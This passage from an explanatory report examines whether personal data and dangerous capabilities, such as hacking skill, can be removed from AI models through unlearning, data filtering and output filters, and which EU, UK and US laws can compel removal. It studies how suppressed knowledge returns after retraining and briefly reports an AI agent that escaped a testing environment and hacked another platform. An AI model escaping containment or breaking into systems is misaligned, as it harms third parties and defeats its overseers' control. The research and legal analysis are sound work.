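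Sharding therefore requires the least retraining for people who appear only once in the training data, whose details a model is least likely to have memorised. A developer could put everything about one person in the same shard, but would need to know whom each document is about.

This design also makes a language model seriously worse, because each smaller model learns from only a twentieth of the text. The developer has to choose it before training, so it cannot help with an existing model such as Llama 3, or with Anna's chatbot if that runs on an ordinary model.

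Sharding is more practical for fine-tuning on a company's own records. A debt collector, for example, usually knows which customer each file belongs to, so it could train a small add-on to the model for each group of customers. When a customer asks for erasure, it could retrain only the add-on for that customer's group and leave the large model unchanged. The proof would again consist of training records.

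### Further training and direct edits

Most unlearning methods for language models start from the finished weights. One common method, called gradient difference, uses two collections of text: a forget set that the model should no longer reproduce and a retain set on which it should perform as before. Training normally lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. Gradient difference raises it for the forget set by minimising

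L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

where α controls how much weight the developer gives to preserving everything else. For Anna, the forget set would contain many versions of the two statements. The retain set would contain general text, correct facts about Anna and, ideally, facts about other people with her name.

This takes far less computing than training a new model. It can also work on the conviction even if the model invented it, because the developer targets the model's output rather than a document. But the developer has to write out Anna's medical history repeatedly to train the model not to mention it.

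Direct editing is more targeted, but the edit that Nolte and colleagues made to GPT-J did not carry over to a differently worded question. A similar edit might correct the answer to "Has Anna Lindqvist been convicted?" but not the answer to "Which accountants in Malmö have committed fraud?"

An edit of this kind replaces one answer with another, so it suits correction better than erasure. The developer could change "convicted of tax fraud" to "no convictions" if it has checked that the person has none. There is no good replacement for the true statement about treatment. Changing it to "never had treatment" would replace a fact with a falsehood, which the GDPR's accuracy rule also covers.

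Neither method produces proof comparable to a training record. Some researchers have shown mathematically that a modified model closely resembles a retrained one. But Bogen and colleagues explain that these guarantees hold only under specific assumptions, and that nearly all the methods that offer them were designed for systems with a fixed set of outputs, such as image classifiers. For a chatbot, the developer can usually offer only a list of prompts that no longer produce the statement. Both methods can also change answers to seemingly unrelated questions in ways nobody can reliably predict.

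### Filtering the output

The quickest response is a filter that blocks any answer linking Anna to a conviction or to addiction treatment. The developer can switch it on the same day, and it works on both statements wherever they came from, but it doesn't change the weights.

A filter could also block accurate answers about someone else, such as another Anna Lindqvist who really does have a conviction that newspapers reported. It can miss answers that identify the accountant without naming her. The developer also normally has to keep some record of the information Anna wanted deleted, so that the filter can recognise it. For a filter covering thousands of applicants, that record would be a list of their most sensitive facts.

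Developers can point to a 2019 EU Court of Justice judgment about removing links from Google's search results for a person's name. The Court required Google to remove the links from the EU countries' versions of its search engine and, where necessary, to take measures that prevent or "seriously discourage" people in those countries from reaching them. Bogen and colleagues read the judgment as not necessarily requiring Google to delete the information from its underlying storage.

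The comparison gives developers only limited support. The main dispute was whether Google had to remove the links worldwide, not whether hiding data is the same as erasing it. The linked pages also belonged to other publishers, whereas an AI developer controls its own weights.

A filter may therefore be enough for one of the statements about Anna but not the other. If the model invented the conviction and the weights hold nothing specific about it, only the output is unlawful, and blocking it solves the problem. If the weights contain information about her treatment, the developer still stores her health data even if a filter blocks the output.

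### Whether unlearning removes information or hides it

Further training is the only one of these methods that seems able to change an existing model's weights broadly at an affordable price, so it matters whether it removes information. Deeb and Roger tested this by trying to recover the information afterward.

The test required facts that can't be guessed from one another. Knowing the year of one twentieth-century event, for example, does not help anyone guess the year of another. The researchers applied unlearning to all the facts in a set, then retrained the model on 628 of them and tested it on the other 157. Retraining should not restore those 157 facts if unlearning had removed them, but it might make the model answer questions about all the facts again if unlearning had only taught it not to answer this sort of question.

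Most of the experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three unlearning methods. The first was gradient difference. The second, RMU, disturbs the model's internal activity when a prompt concerns the unwanted topic and tries to preserve that activity otherwise. The third trained the model on incorrect answers. The main results come from versions of the model that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on material they were supposed to keep.

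Three of the four sets contained facts the model had learned in its original training: the years of events, questions from MMLU (a general knowledge test), and questions from WMDP. Li and colleagues published WMDP in 2024 to measure hazardous knowledge with multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Researchers commonly run it before and after unlearning and treat a lower score as success. Deeb and Roger used only part of it, because some of its questions test skills rather than facts or rely on the same facts as other questions.

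Unlearning with RMU or gradient difference lowered the scores on all three sets, while training on incorrect answers had less effect. After retraining, however, every method's score returned to at least 88% of the original model's score after the same retraining. Much stronger unlearning did little to prevent this recovery. In one experiment with RMU, accuracy on the material to be kept fell to 25%, about the level of guessing on a four-option test, and retraining still recovered most of the years the model was meant to forget.

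The 88% figure somewhat overstates how much information survived, because guessing gets a quarter of the answers right. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, which is roughly four-fifths of the original model's advantage over guessing. That is still far too much to call the facts erased.

The results differed for information the model had learned in fine-tuning. Deeb and Roger invented names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them and then tried to remove them. RMU again left most of the information recoverable. For gradient difference and training on incorrect answers, the recovery rate, and therefore the model's score, was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31% after the same retraining. On this evidence, the two methods left little or nothing the test could detect.

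This is encouraging for the debt collector, whose customers' details entered the model through fine-tuning, although the result comes from a single dataset. It is less encouraging for Anna, whose details were in the original training data. The facts in the test were also mostly well known, unlike hers. A detail from a few dozen web pages might be easier to remove, but the experiment did not measure this.

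Deeb and Roger built a model to test whether a method could hide each fact separately, so that recovering some would not reveal the others. They fine-tuned only the first half of its layers until it gave 98% of a set of invented birth dates correctly. They then trained only the second half to suppress some of the dates and keep the rest, so the information had to remain in the first half. Accuracy on the suppressed dates fell to 35%, compared with 82% on the others, and retraining raised it to 83%.

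The test might still miss information if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, so a low recovery rate does not prove removal. A high rate is much stronger evidence that the information remained, because the retraining did not supply the answers. The experiments date from 2024 and mostly concern one fairly small model, and later methods may do better.

Other evidence supports this. Researchers changed the format of their questions and recovered information about the world of *Harry Potter* from a model that had supposedly unlearned it. RMU resisted many automated attacks but not prompts that people wrote by hand. According to Bogen and colleagues, researchers have restored a model's answers about biological hazards by training it further on harmless, unrelated material.

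That last result matters for data protection because suppressed information can return without anyone looking for it. A developer might "unlearn" Anna's treatment from an open-weight model, only for a company to fine-tune the model to write marketing emails and unintentionally make the information available again.

Many evaluations are also easier than real requests. Hazardous biology is easy to separate from general web text, but Anna's name, employer and home town appear both in the data the developer should remove and in the data it should keep. The *BLUR* benchmark (2025) is designed for this kind of overlap. WMDP's multiple-choice format also does not test whether a user can supply the missing information in the prompt and have the model reason from it.

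### Whether reasonable efforts are enough

Bogen and colleagues conclude that neither removal nor suppression can substitute for the other. In their example, a developer completely removes a person's records from a model. A user then enters that person's age, address and other details, and the model infers a health condition from what it learned about similar people. The output may be sensitive and correct even though none of the person's data remain.

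A good reason not to judge erasure by outputs alone is that a model may make the same inference about someone with or without their records. Under the comparison in the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation, such a model does not relate to that person. The developer would have met its duty to erase data from the weights, but might still need a filter because the inference itself is personal data.

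Laws often require reasonable measures rather than perfect ones, a point Bogen and colleagues largely accept. They doubt that unlearning will improve much soon, and suggest that judges and regulators decide in advance what counts as a developer's best effort. If a developer removed the documents it could find and suppressed related outputs, they would not expect it to face a massive fine just because the model still occasionally produced something similar. One measure of success would be how hard it is to extract the information afterwards.

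That approach suits a regulator choosing a penalty, but Article 17 is less flexible. It lists exceptions, such as for freedom of expression and legal claims, but none for erasure that takes too much effort. The GDPR does include such limits for some related duties. A controller that has published data need only take reasonable steps to tell other controllers about an erasure request, and it doesn't have to notify recipients if that would be impossible or require disproportionate effort. Since the legislature wrote limits into those duties, a developer can't assume that the duty to erase has one too.

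The effort needed to recover data matters instead because it affects whether the data counts as personal data. If unlearning makes the likelihood of recovering Anna's treatment insignificant, the weights no longer contain personal data about it under the GDPR, even if some trace remains. Suppression inside the weights could therefore count as erasure if it is robust enough.

How robust the erasure has to be depends on who can access the weights. If the developer publishes them, anyone can try to recover the erased information, as Deeb and Roger did. The EDPB does not want authorities to rely on a lack of motivation, even though few people would go to that trouble for data about a private individual.

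### Unlearning and filters in the EDPB's opinion

The EDPB mentions both techniques in its opinion on AI models. In paragraph 102, it suggests that developers let people report that a model has memorised or regurgitated their data, and explain how to reproduce the result. The developer can then try to reproduce it and assess which unlearning techniques would help. Anna would need to send the prompts that produced the two statements.

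Paragraph 107 covers models already in use. It mentions output filters and, separately, "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data". The word "attempt" leaves open whether these techniques work, and "remove or suppress" treats the two as alternatives. The paragraph also gives output filters as an example of measures to prevent the storage of personal data, but filtering a model's answers cannot prevent the model from storing data.

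Both paragraphs belong to a list of extra safeguards that can help a developer show that its legitimate interest outweighs people's rights. They don't explain how to comply with Article 17. The EDPB warns against confusing these safeguards with measures the GDPR requires anyway. One of the safeguards it lists is letting people have their data erased even when none of the grounds in Article 17 applies. A developer that offers unlearning therefore has a better argument for running the model, but it has not necessarily met Anna's request.

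### The proposed rule on sensitive data in models

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would address the gap between removal and suppression more directly, but only for sensitive data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing sensitive information, such as a person's health, religion or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that a strict reading of this rule would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful, because any collection of text that large will include some sensitive data.

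The Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI, with conditions in a new Article 9(5), which the Council of European Dentists reproduces in CED (2026). Developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data. They would also have to remove any they still find in their datasets or "in the AI system or AI model". If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would have to at least protect the data and, according to ztfr.eu's summary, keep it out of outputs and away from third parties.

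The duty to remove sensitive data from a model makes sense only if models can contain personal data, and the Hamburg paper denied that they can.

EU member states kept the basic idea in their October 2026 negotiating position. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), their version covers sensitive data only if it remains in the training data incidentally, not if a developer collected it deliberately. Companies would have to delete what they find or, if that is technically impossible, prevent it from appearing in outputs or reaching others.

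If the final text requires technical impossibility, it will be much stricter than the Commission's proposal. Retraining a model without certain documents is nearly always possible but expensive, so a developer could easily argue that doing it for one person is disproportionate, but not that it is impossible.

noyb's *AI*, a statement by the Austrian privacy group, describes the member states as having "passed" a change that creates "massive loopholes for AI". They have agreed only on what to ask for in negotiations.

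Under the Commission's version, the developer would learn from Anna's letter that its model contains health data, which would trigger the duty to remove it. The developer would probably reply that retraining is disproportionate and add a filter instead. It could not rely on the same rule for the alleged conviction or for an ordinary fact such as her home address, because Article 9 covers neither. Developers would have an express alternative to removal for some of the most sensitive information in a model but not for other information.

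The rule would not necessarily override Article 17 either. A developer that met the rule's conditions for processing sensitive data could argue that it was processing Anna's data lawfully, but she could still object to the processing and ask for erasure on that ground. KIberblick reports that the member states' text expressly preserves the right to object for all AI processing, whatever its legal basis.

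The alternative to removal may not be available for open-weight models. If a developer's weights contain Anna's medical history, publishing them would pass that data to third parties, so the developer would have to remove it first or not publish the weights.

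## How a dangerous capability differs from stored data

Anna Lindqvist can quote the two statements she wants erased, and the developer can test whether its chatbot still produces them. A government that wants a model to stop helping people break into computers is objecting to an ability rather than to specific text it could quote. Even the developer may not know which training material gave the model that ability.

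### What a capability is

A capability is what a model can reliably do on a class of tasks when a competent person prompts it, trains it further or gives it tools. A model that refuses a task may therefore still have the capability. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, July 2026), British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with American models whose safeguards they had switched off. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that this reduced refusals and let the testers measure the most those models could do.

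The result also depends on what the testers provide. TechInformed reports that in a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached 28.5. The initial access to the network came from the testers, not from the model's weights. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it such access.

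A capability differs from a stored item, such as a song lyric, in four ways:

1. **Source.** A lyric comes from documents that someone can name. A capability may come from thousands of documents or from practice tasks, and often nobody knows which of them mattered.
2. **Comparison with an original.** A lyric has an original to test against, but a capability needs a chosen set of tasks and a pass mark.
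3. **Effect of removing the source.** A new model trained without any copy of the lyric can't recite it. A new model may still learn a capability from the remaining data.
4. **Dependence on conditions.** A memorised lyric is in the weights whether or not a prompt brings it out. A capability can grow after the developer has finished training, because users can add documents, tools or further training.

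### Four test cases

If a model has memorised a restricted laboratory manual word for word, the manual is a stored item on all four points. But a new model trained without the manual may still be able to explain much of its content, because textbooks and papers cover the same material. Reciting the manual is also a different ability from helping a reader whose experiment has gone wrong.

An ability assembled from many harmless texts is much harder to trace. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 picked up some basic French even though OpenAI trained it on English documents that only occasionally contained a few words of French. The model learned from fragments inside documents that nobody would have labelled as French.

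This example doesn't show that a model can acquire a dangerous skill from data with no dangerous content. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists that as an unanswered question. Some evidence comes from image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) describes models trained only on pictures that a safety classifier had passed. One still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time, and further training on attractive pictures, all rated safe, raised the figure to 25.3%. The classifier may have missed some unsafe pictures in the original data, so this doesn't prove that harmless pictures alone can teach a model to make unsafe ones.

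A skill gained by reinforcement learning may have no source text, because the model learns from its own attempts at a task. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A developer can look up which tasks it used and delete some of them, but related tasks may teach much the same skill. For example, a model that practises finding bugs in order to fix them also gets better at finding bugs that an attacker could use.

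Imitation of a living artist or a real person falls between the manual and the bug-finding skill. An artist's pictures are an identifiable source, but a model can also learn the style from imitators. There is no single original to compare a new picture with, and copyright does not generally protect a style itself. A person's face or voice is closer to stored data, because an imitation can be compared with photographs or recordings of the person. The EDPB's example of a voice generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings is a clear case. But a user can upload a photograph of someone and ask a general image model to put that person in a new scene. The likeness then comes from the prompt, so deleting every picture of the person from the training data would not prevent it.

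### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Data filtering is the most direct test of whether removing the sources removes the capability, because researchers can train otherwise similar models with and without the material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to remove biological knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

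The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the suspect documents from the final stage and kept about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The unfiltered model scored just over 50% on the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Random guessing would score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers also used versions that are harder to pass with such shortcuts. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering lowered the multiple-choice score by less than circuit breaking did, a method applied after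 training that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

Filtering had a clearer advantage when the researchers tried to restore the knowledge by training the models for another 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of papers on the hazardous topics. The filtered models resisted this much better than the others. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

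O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle, since each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They expect the data to be harder to get than the computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material.

Filtering also failed to stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract this way, but no defence withstood further training combined with a prompt that contained the answer. Filtering removed facts but not the ability to read and apply them, so a filtered model with a search engine may be able to do much of what an unfiltered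 one can.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as writing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Their explanation is speculative, but it fits earlier experiments in which filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate. Filtering therefore works best on the part of a capability that most resembles stored data.

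Anthropic researchers found a smaller effect in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). They removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained a "medium" model from scratch on the rest. It scored 30.8% on hazardous questions, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model. They describe this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above guessing and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. Performance on general knowledge, coding and prose did not drop significantly. The unfiltered model scored only slightly better than guessing, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models. The researchers also did not test whether further training would restore the lost points.

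They also found that the dangerous documents are hard to specify. Their most accurate classifier on artificial test documents needed too much compute to run on everything, so they used it only to recheck documents that a less compute-intensive classifier had flagged. Models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the hazardous questions than models trained with no filter. The researchers suspect this happened because real documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

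Results from 2026 are more encouraging, though mostly for small models. Rathi and Radford filtered out individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was much less effective, with results equivalent to using 1/30 of the computing power. With either kind of filtering, the largest models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects, including biology. Filtering worked better as the models got larger, which partly eases the concern that bigger models learn more from whatever a filter misses.

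Developers can also train a model against the unwanted subject while it is still learning everything else. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined this with filtering in a one-billion-parameter model. Matching an unfiltered model then took an attacker over 20 times as many tokens of medical text as it did after filtering alone.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions what such measurements mean. If a filter catches everything, then

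I(D_H; Θ) = 0

where D_H is the hazardous data and Θ the trained weights. This resembles Deeb and Roger's condition for successful unlearning, and here it means that the weights reveal nothing about the particular hazardous documents left out. But the safe data may still support the hazardous task, and the equation does not determine how quickly the model would learn that task later. A cheap adjustment to some of the weights in O'Brien and colleagues' models, which did not change what the models could do, was enough to make the unfiltered model slower to retrain than a filtered one. Part of the resistance in the original experiment may therefore reflect how the weights were arranged, not what information they lacked.

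### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters miss some documents, and a model can learn from them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this by reserving a small share of a model's weights for the knowledge they planned to remove. During training, text labelled as belonging to the unwanted subject changed only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, the researchers switched those weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining text was unlabelled and could change any weight. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

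Researchers tested the method on biology with a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. The method removed more biology knowledge than a strict filter that also dropped all articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, and it kept more knowledge of those subjects. However, the model needed about 5% more computing power to reach the same general performance.

The researchers had to train the model on 92 million tokens of biology text to bring its knowledge of biology back to the level of an unfiltered model. A model trained with the strict filter needed the same amount, and one trained with a filter for biology articles alone needed 85 million tokens. After RMU, one of the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested, the model needed only 13 million.

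The method's main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained a model on English and Spanish children's stories and tried to remove the Spanish, but left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, the unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed those weights too.

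The researchers used tiny models and measured how well they predicted text, not whether they could do anything dangerous. The researchers also expect the method to fail, as filtering does, when a user supplies the missing information in the prompt. If the method works at full scale, it would put knowledge of a subject in a known part of the weights, which ordinary training doesn't do. A developer could then keep the complete model for trusted users and release a version without that part. But the developer has to choose the subject before training, so applying the method to an existing model would require retraining it.

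### Kimi K3.1 Pro

The filtering experiments mostly concern factual knowledge. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in October 2026, offers a rare comparison for a practical skill. Moonshot's launch post describes it as Kimi K3 with much more training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of tasks.

As this training continued, Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the skill to security material in the data for "mid-training", a stage after the initial training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That may be true of Moonshot's intentions, but the training did include security tasks.

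For the public release, Moonshot removed security data from both stages and kept the general coding tasks. It compared two versions of the model on an internal test, in which a model has three attempts to produce a working attack on each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

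The removal doubled the share of unsolved tasks from 9.5% to 19%, so its effect is larger than it first looks. Allowing three attempts per task also makes the gap look smaller. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 54% to 43%.

But removing the security data undid only 9.5 points of the 57.5-point improvement over Kimi K3, or about a sixth. Much of the rest probably came from general coding practice. Some may have come from security material that the removal missed, or from what Kimi K3 had learned in its initial training, which the removal did not cover. The scores don't show how much each of these contributed, because the new model differs from Kimi K3 in far more than its security data.

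The percentages also don't show how much of the 9.5-point gap is due to chance. Models that solved 19 and 17 of 21 tasks would get the same scores as models that solved 181 and 162 of 200. On the smaller test, a difference of two tasks would be very weak evidence that one model is better.

The comparison also leaves out what other people can do with the model. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can train the model further on security material. Moonshot's figures do not show how much of that training would restore the missing 9.5 points. The company justifies the release by saying that K3.1 Pro is no better at hacking than closed models that had been available for at least three months, and that defenders need such tools too. That may be a good reason to publish the model, but Moonshot is not claiming in this argument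 that it removed the capability.

If a regulator had ordered Moonshot to delete all security data from these two stages, the company could have fully complied and still released a model that solves four out of five tasks on this test. An order that set a maximum score would have required a different change, perhaps less coding training overall, which would have made the model worse at its main use.

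### From stored data to an order against a capability

A court or regulator that has found training data in a model's weights might want to use that finding to have a dangerous capability removed. The argument would need these steps:

1. The weights contain a particular document.
2. The law allows an authority to order the removal of that document from the weights.
3. The model has the capability because its weights contain the document.
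4. Without the document, the model would not have the capability.
5. The authority can therefore order the removal of the capability.

The argument works for the memorised laboratory manual if the capability is reciting the manual. Extracting the text from the model can establish the first premise. The second holds if someone owns the copyright or the manual contains personal data, although neither copyright law nor data protection law treats danger as a reason for removal. The third and fourth are true almost by definition, because a model can't recite a long text it wasn't trained on.

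The argument fails if the capability in question is the ability to help someone carry out the manual's procedures. The first two premises are still true, but the model may have learned the same things from other documents, so removing the manual may change very little. O'Brien and colleagues had to remove more than 8% of all documents to reduce their models' performance to chance. Most of that material was not hazardous. Shilov and colleagues point out that when the classifier caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. An effective order would therefore have to cover many harmless documents, and a finding about one manual would not justify removing them.

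No court is likely to accept a weaker version of the third premise, in which the document only has to have contributed to the capability. Nearly everything in the training data contributes a little to a model's general skill with language, so this version would let the owner of any memorised text demand the removal of almost any capability.

The argument may fail at its first premise for a skill gained by reinforcement learning, because there may be no document to find. It is stronger for the voice generator fine-tuned on one person's recordings. The model can imitate that person's voice because it was trained on those recordings, and a model without that training would need a user to supply a sample.

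A court's finding that a model contains no copies of its training data does not show that the model is harmless. Kimi K3.1 Pro can write working attacks for most of the flaws in Moonshot's test, even though it may be unable to recite any security manual.

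## Legal powers to compel removal, and what the storage rulings imply

Some laws apply directly to what a model can do, or to what people can make with it, so a regulator that wants a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro to stop helping attackers does not have to find a security manual in its weights. The laws described here require safeguards, restrict the supply of a model, or punish people for having certain tools, but none requires a developer to delete a skill from the weights.

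### The AI Act's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act (2024) has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93* allows the European Commission to request three kinds of measures from a model's provider, where "necessary and appropriate":

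- steps to comply with the provider's basic duties, such as documenting the model and having a copyright policy;
- measures to mitigate a risk, if a Commission evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a "systemic risk" in the EU;
- restricting the supply of the model, withdrawing it from the market or recalling it.

Before making a request, the Commission can discuss the problem with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

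*Article 93 Power to request measures*, Springlex's unofficial copy of the Act's text, defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" that significantly affects the EU market, for example by endangering public health or security. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. A model's hacking skill could stop counting as high-impact once newer models are better, even though it is still as useful to an attacker. The Act partly prevents this by presuming that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations has high-impact capabilities.

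Of the powers described here, this one comes closest to an order against a capability, but it does not specify what should happen to the weights. A provider could respond to a concern about hacking by retraining the model, filtering its output or checking who uses it. Withdrawing the model would take it off the market without destroying the weights.

An open-weight model would be hard to recall because other people already hold copies. The Act defines recalling an AI system as getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it, but it does not define recalling a model.

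The European Commission says in its answers to common questions that these rules apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based and whether or not it charges, so they also cover providers who publish weights for free.

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026) and sent providers its first formal questions on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic have since received requests about incidents in which their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

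Those incidents have exposed a possible gap in the Act. One of OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission may have little power over a dangerous capability until the developer puts the model on the market, which may be too late if the model is open-weight.

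In late November 2026 the Commission was still gathering information, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The newsletter also summarises an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urge the EU to follow up with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, which they want the EU to be able to verify.

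### The EU ban on nudification tools

The EU regulates one harmful use of AI in much more detail. A ban on nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, has applied since 2 December 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). The ban comes from an amendment to the AI Act that became law in July 2026. The proposed changes to the GDPR belong to the same Digital Omnibus package but are still under negotiation.

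The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit material about an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, and all child sexual abuse material. A company may not put a system that generates such material on the market if either of these is true:

- generating it is the system's intended purpose;
- the system's design, training or capabilities make it a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

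The amendment's explanatory recitals state that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate or manipulate images. A general image model therefore needs adequate safeguards, meaning ones that match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples in the recitals include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Only some of these measures change the weights, and the provider can usually choose which to use.

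Providers of open-weight models probably have less choice. A user can often disable a separate filter by deleting a few lines of code, which is hardly a significant technical modification, so an open-weight image model may need safeguards in the weights themselves. It is less clear what happens if someone else publishes an add-on that restores the model's ability to produce nudes. Making the add-on takes skill, but users may only have to download it. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban might settle this. They are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

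Users break the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. Producing it by accident, or using a poorly protected system for something else, is not a breach. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

The AI Office enforces the ban when a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, or when a system is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities handle most other cases. The AI Office can inspect business premises, demand access to a system and set a deadline for compliance. It also has the corrective powers in the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, which include requiring a company to destroy a product or make it inoperable.

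In principle, then, an authority could have a nudification system destroyed without proving that its weights contain any photographs. If the system is an app built on a general image model, shutting down the app would normally be enough. If somebody has fine-tuned a model specifically to undress people, destroying the fine-tuned weights is easier to justify, because they have few other uses.

### British and American laws

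Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, as introduced in February 2025, makes it a criminal offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The tool can be a program or any other electronic file, but someone must have made or adapted it for that purpose. A general image model does not qualify merely because people could misuse it, but a version fine-tuned on abuse images does.

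Under this offence, a person who has such a file must get rid of it, but nobody has to repair the weights. Because the offence covers possession, it can also apply to people who downloaded the file and never used it, whom the EU's ban does not cover.

American laws deal mostly with outputs and with developers' safety procedures. The federal Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but it does not require the model that generated an image to be taken offline.

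California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not authorise officials to order the removal of a capability. New York's legislature went further in June 2025 and voted to prohibit the release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law.

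### Four grounds for a removal order

These laws add two grounds to the ones that data protection and copyright authorities have used. The table compares all four.

| Ground | What someone must prove | What has to change | Who has to comply | How to test compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored content | A particular work or a person's data is recoverable from the weights; under the GDPR, the developer may have to show that it isn't | The weights, unless the holder obtains a licence or another legal basis | Potentially anyone who holds a copy within the law's reach | Extraction attempts and training records |
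| Unlawful training | The company broke the law when it obtained or used the data | The company deletes the model, whatever it contains | The company named in the order | Sworn statements and company records |
| Harmful outputs | The system foreseeably produces prohibited material and lacks adequate safeguards | The system's behaviour, by any method that works | The provider, and users who make the material deliberately | Test prompts, including attempts to get around safeguards |
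| Capability threshold | The model performs a defined set of tasks above a set level, under stated conditions | Enough to bring the risk down: safeguards, limited access or withdrawal | The provider that supplies the model | Performance tests with skilled prompting, tools and, for open weights, further training |

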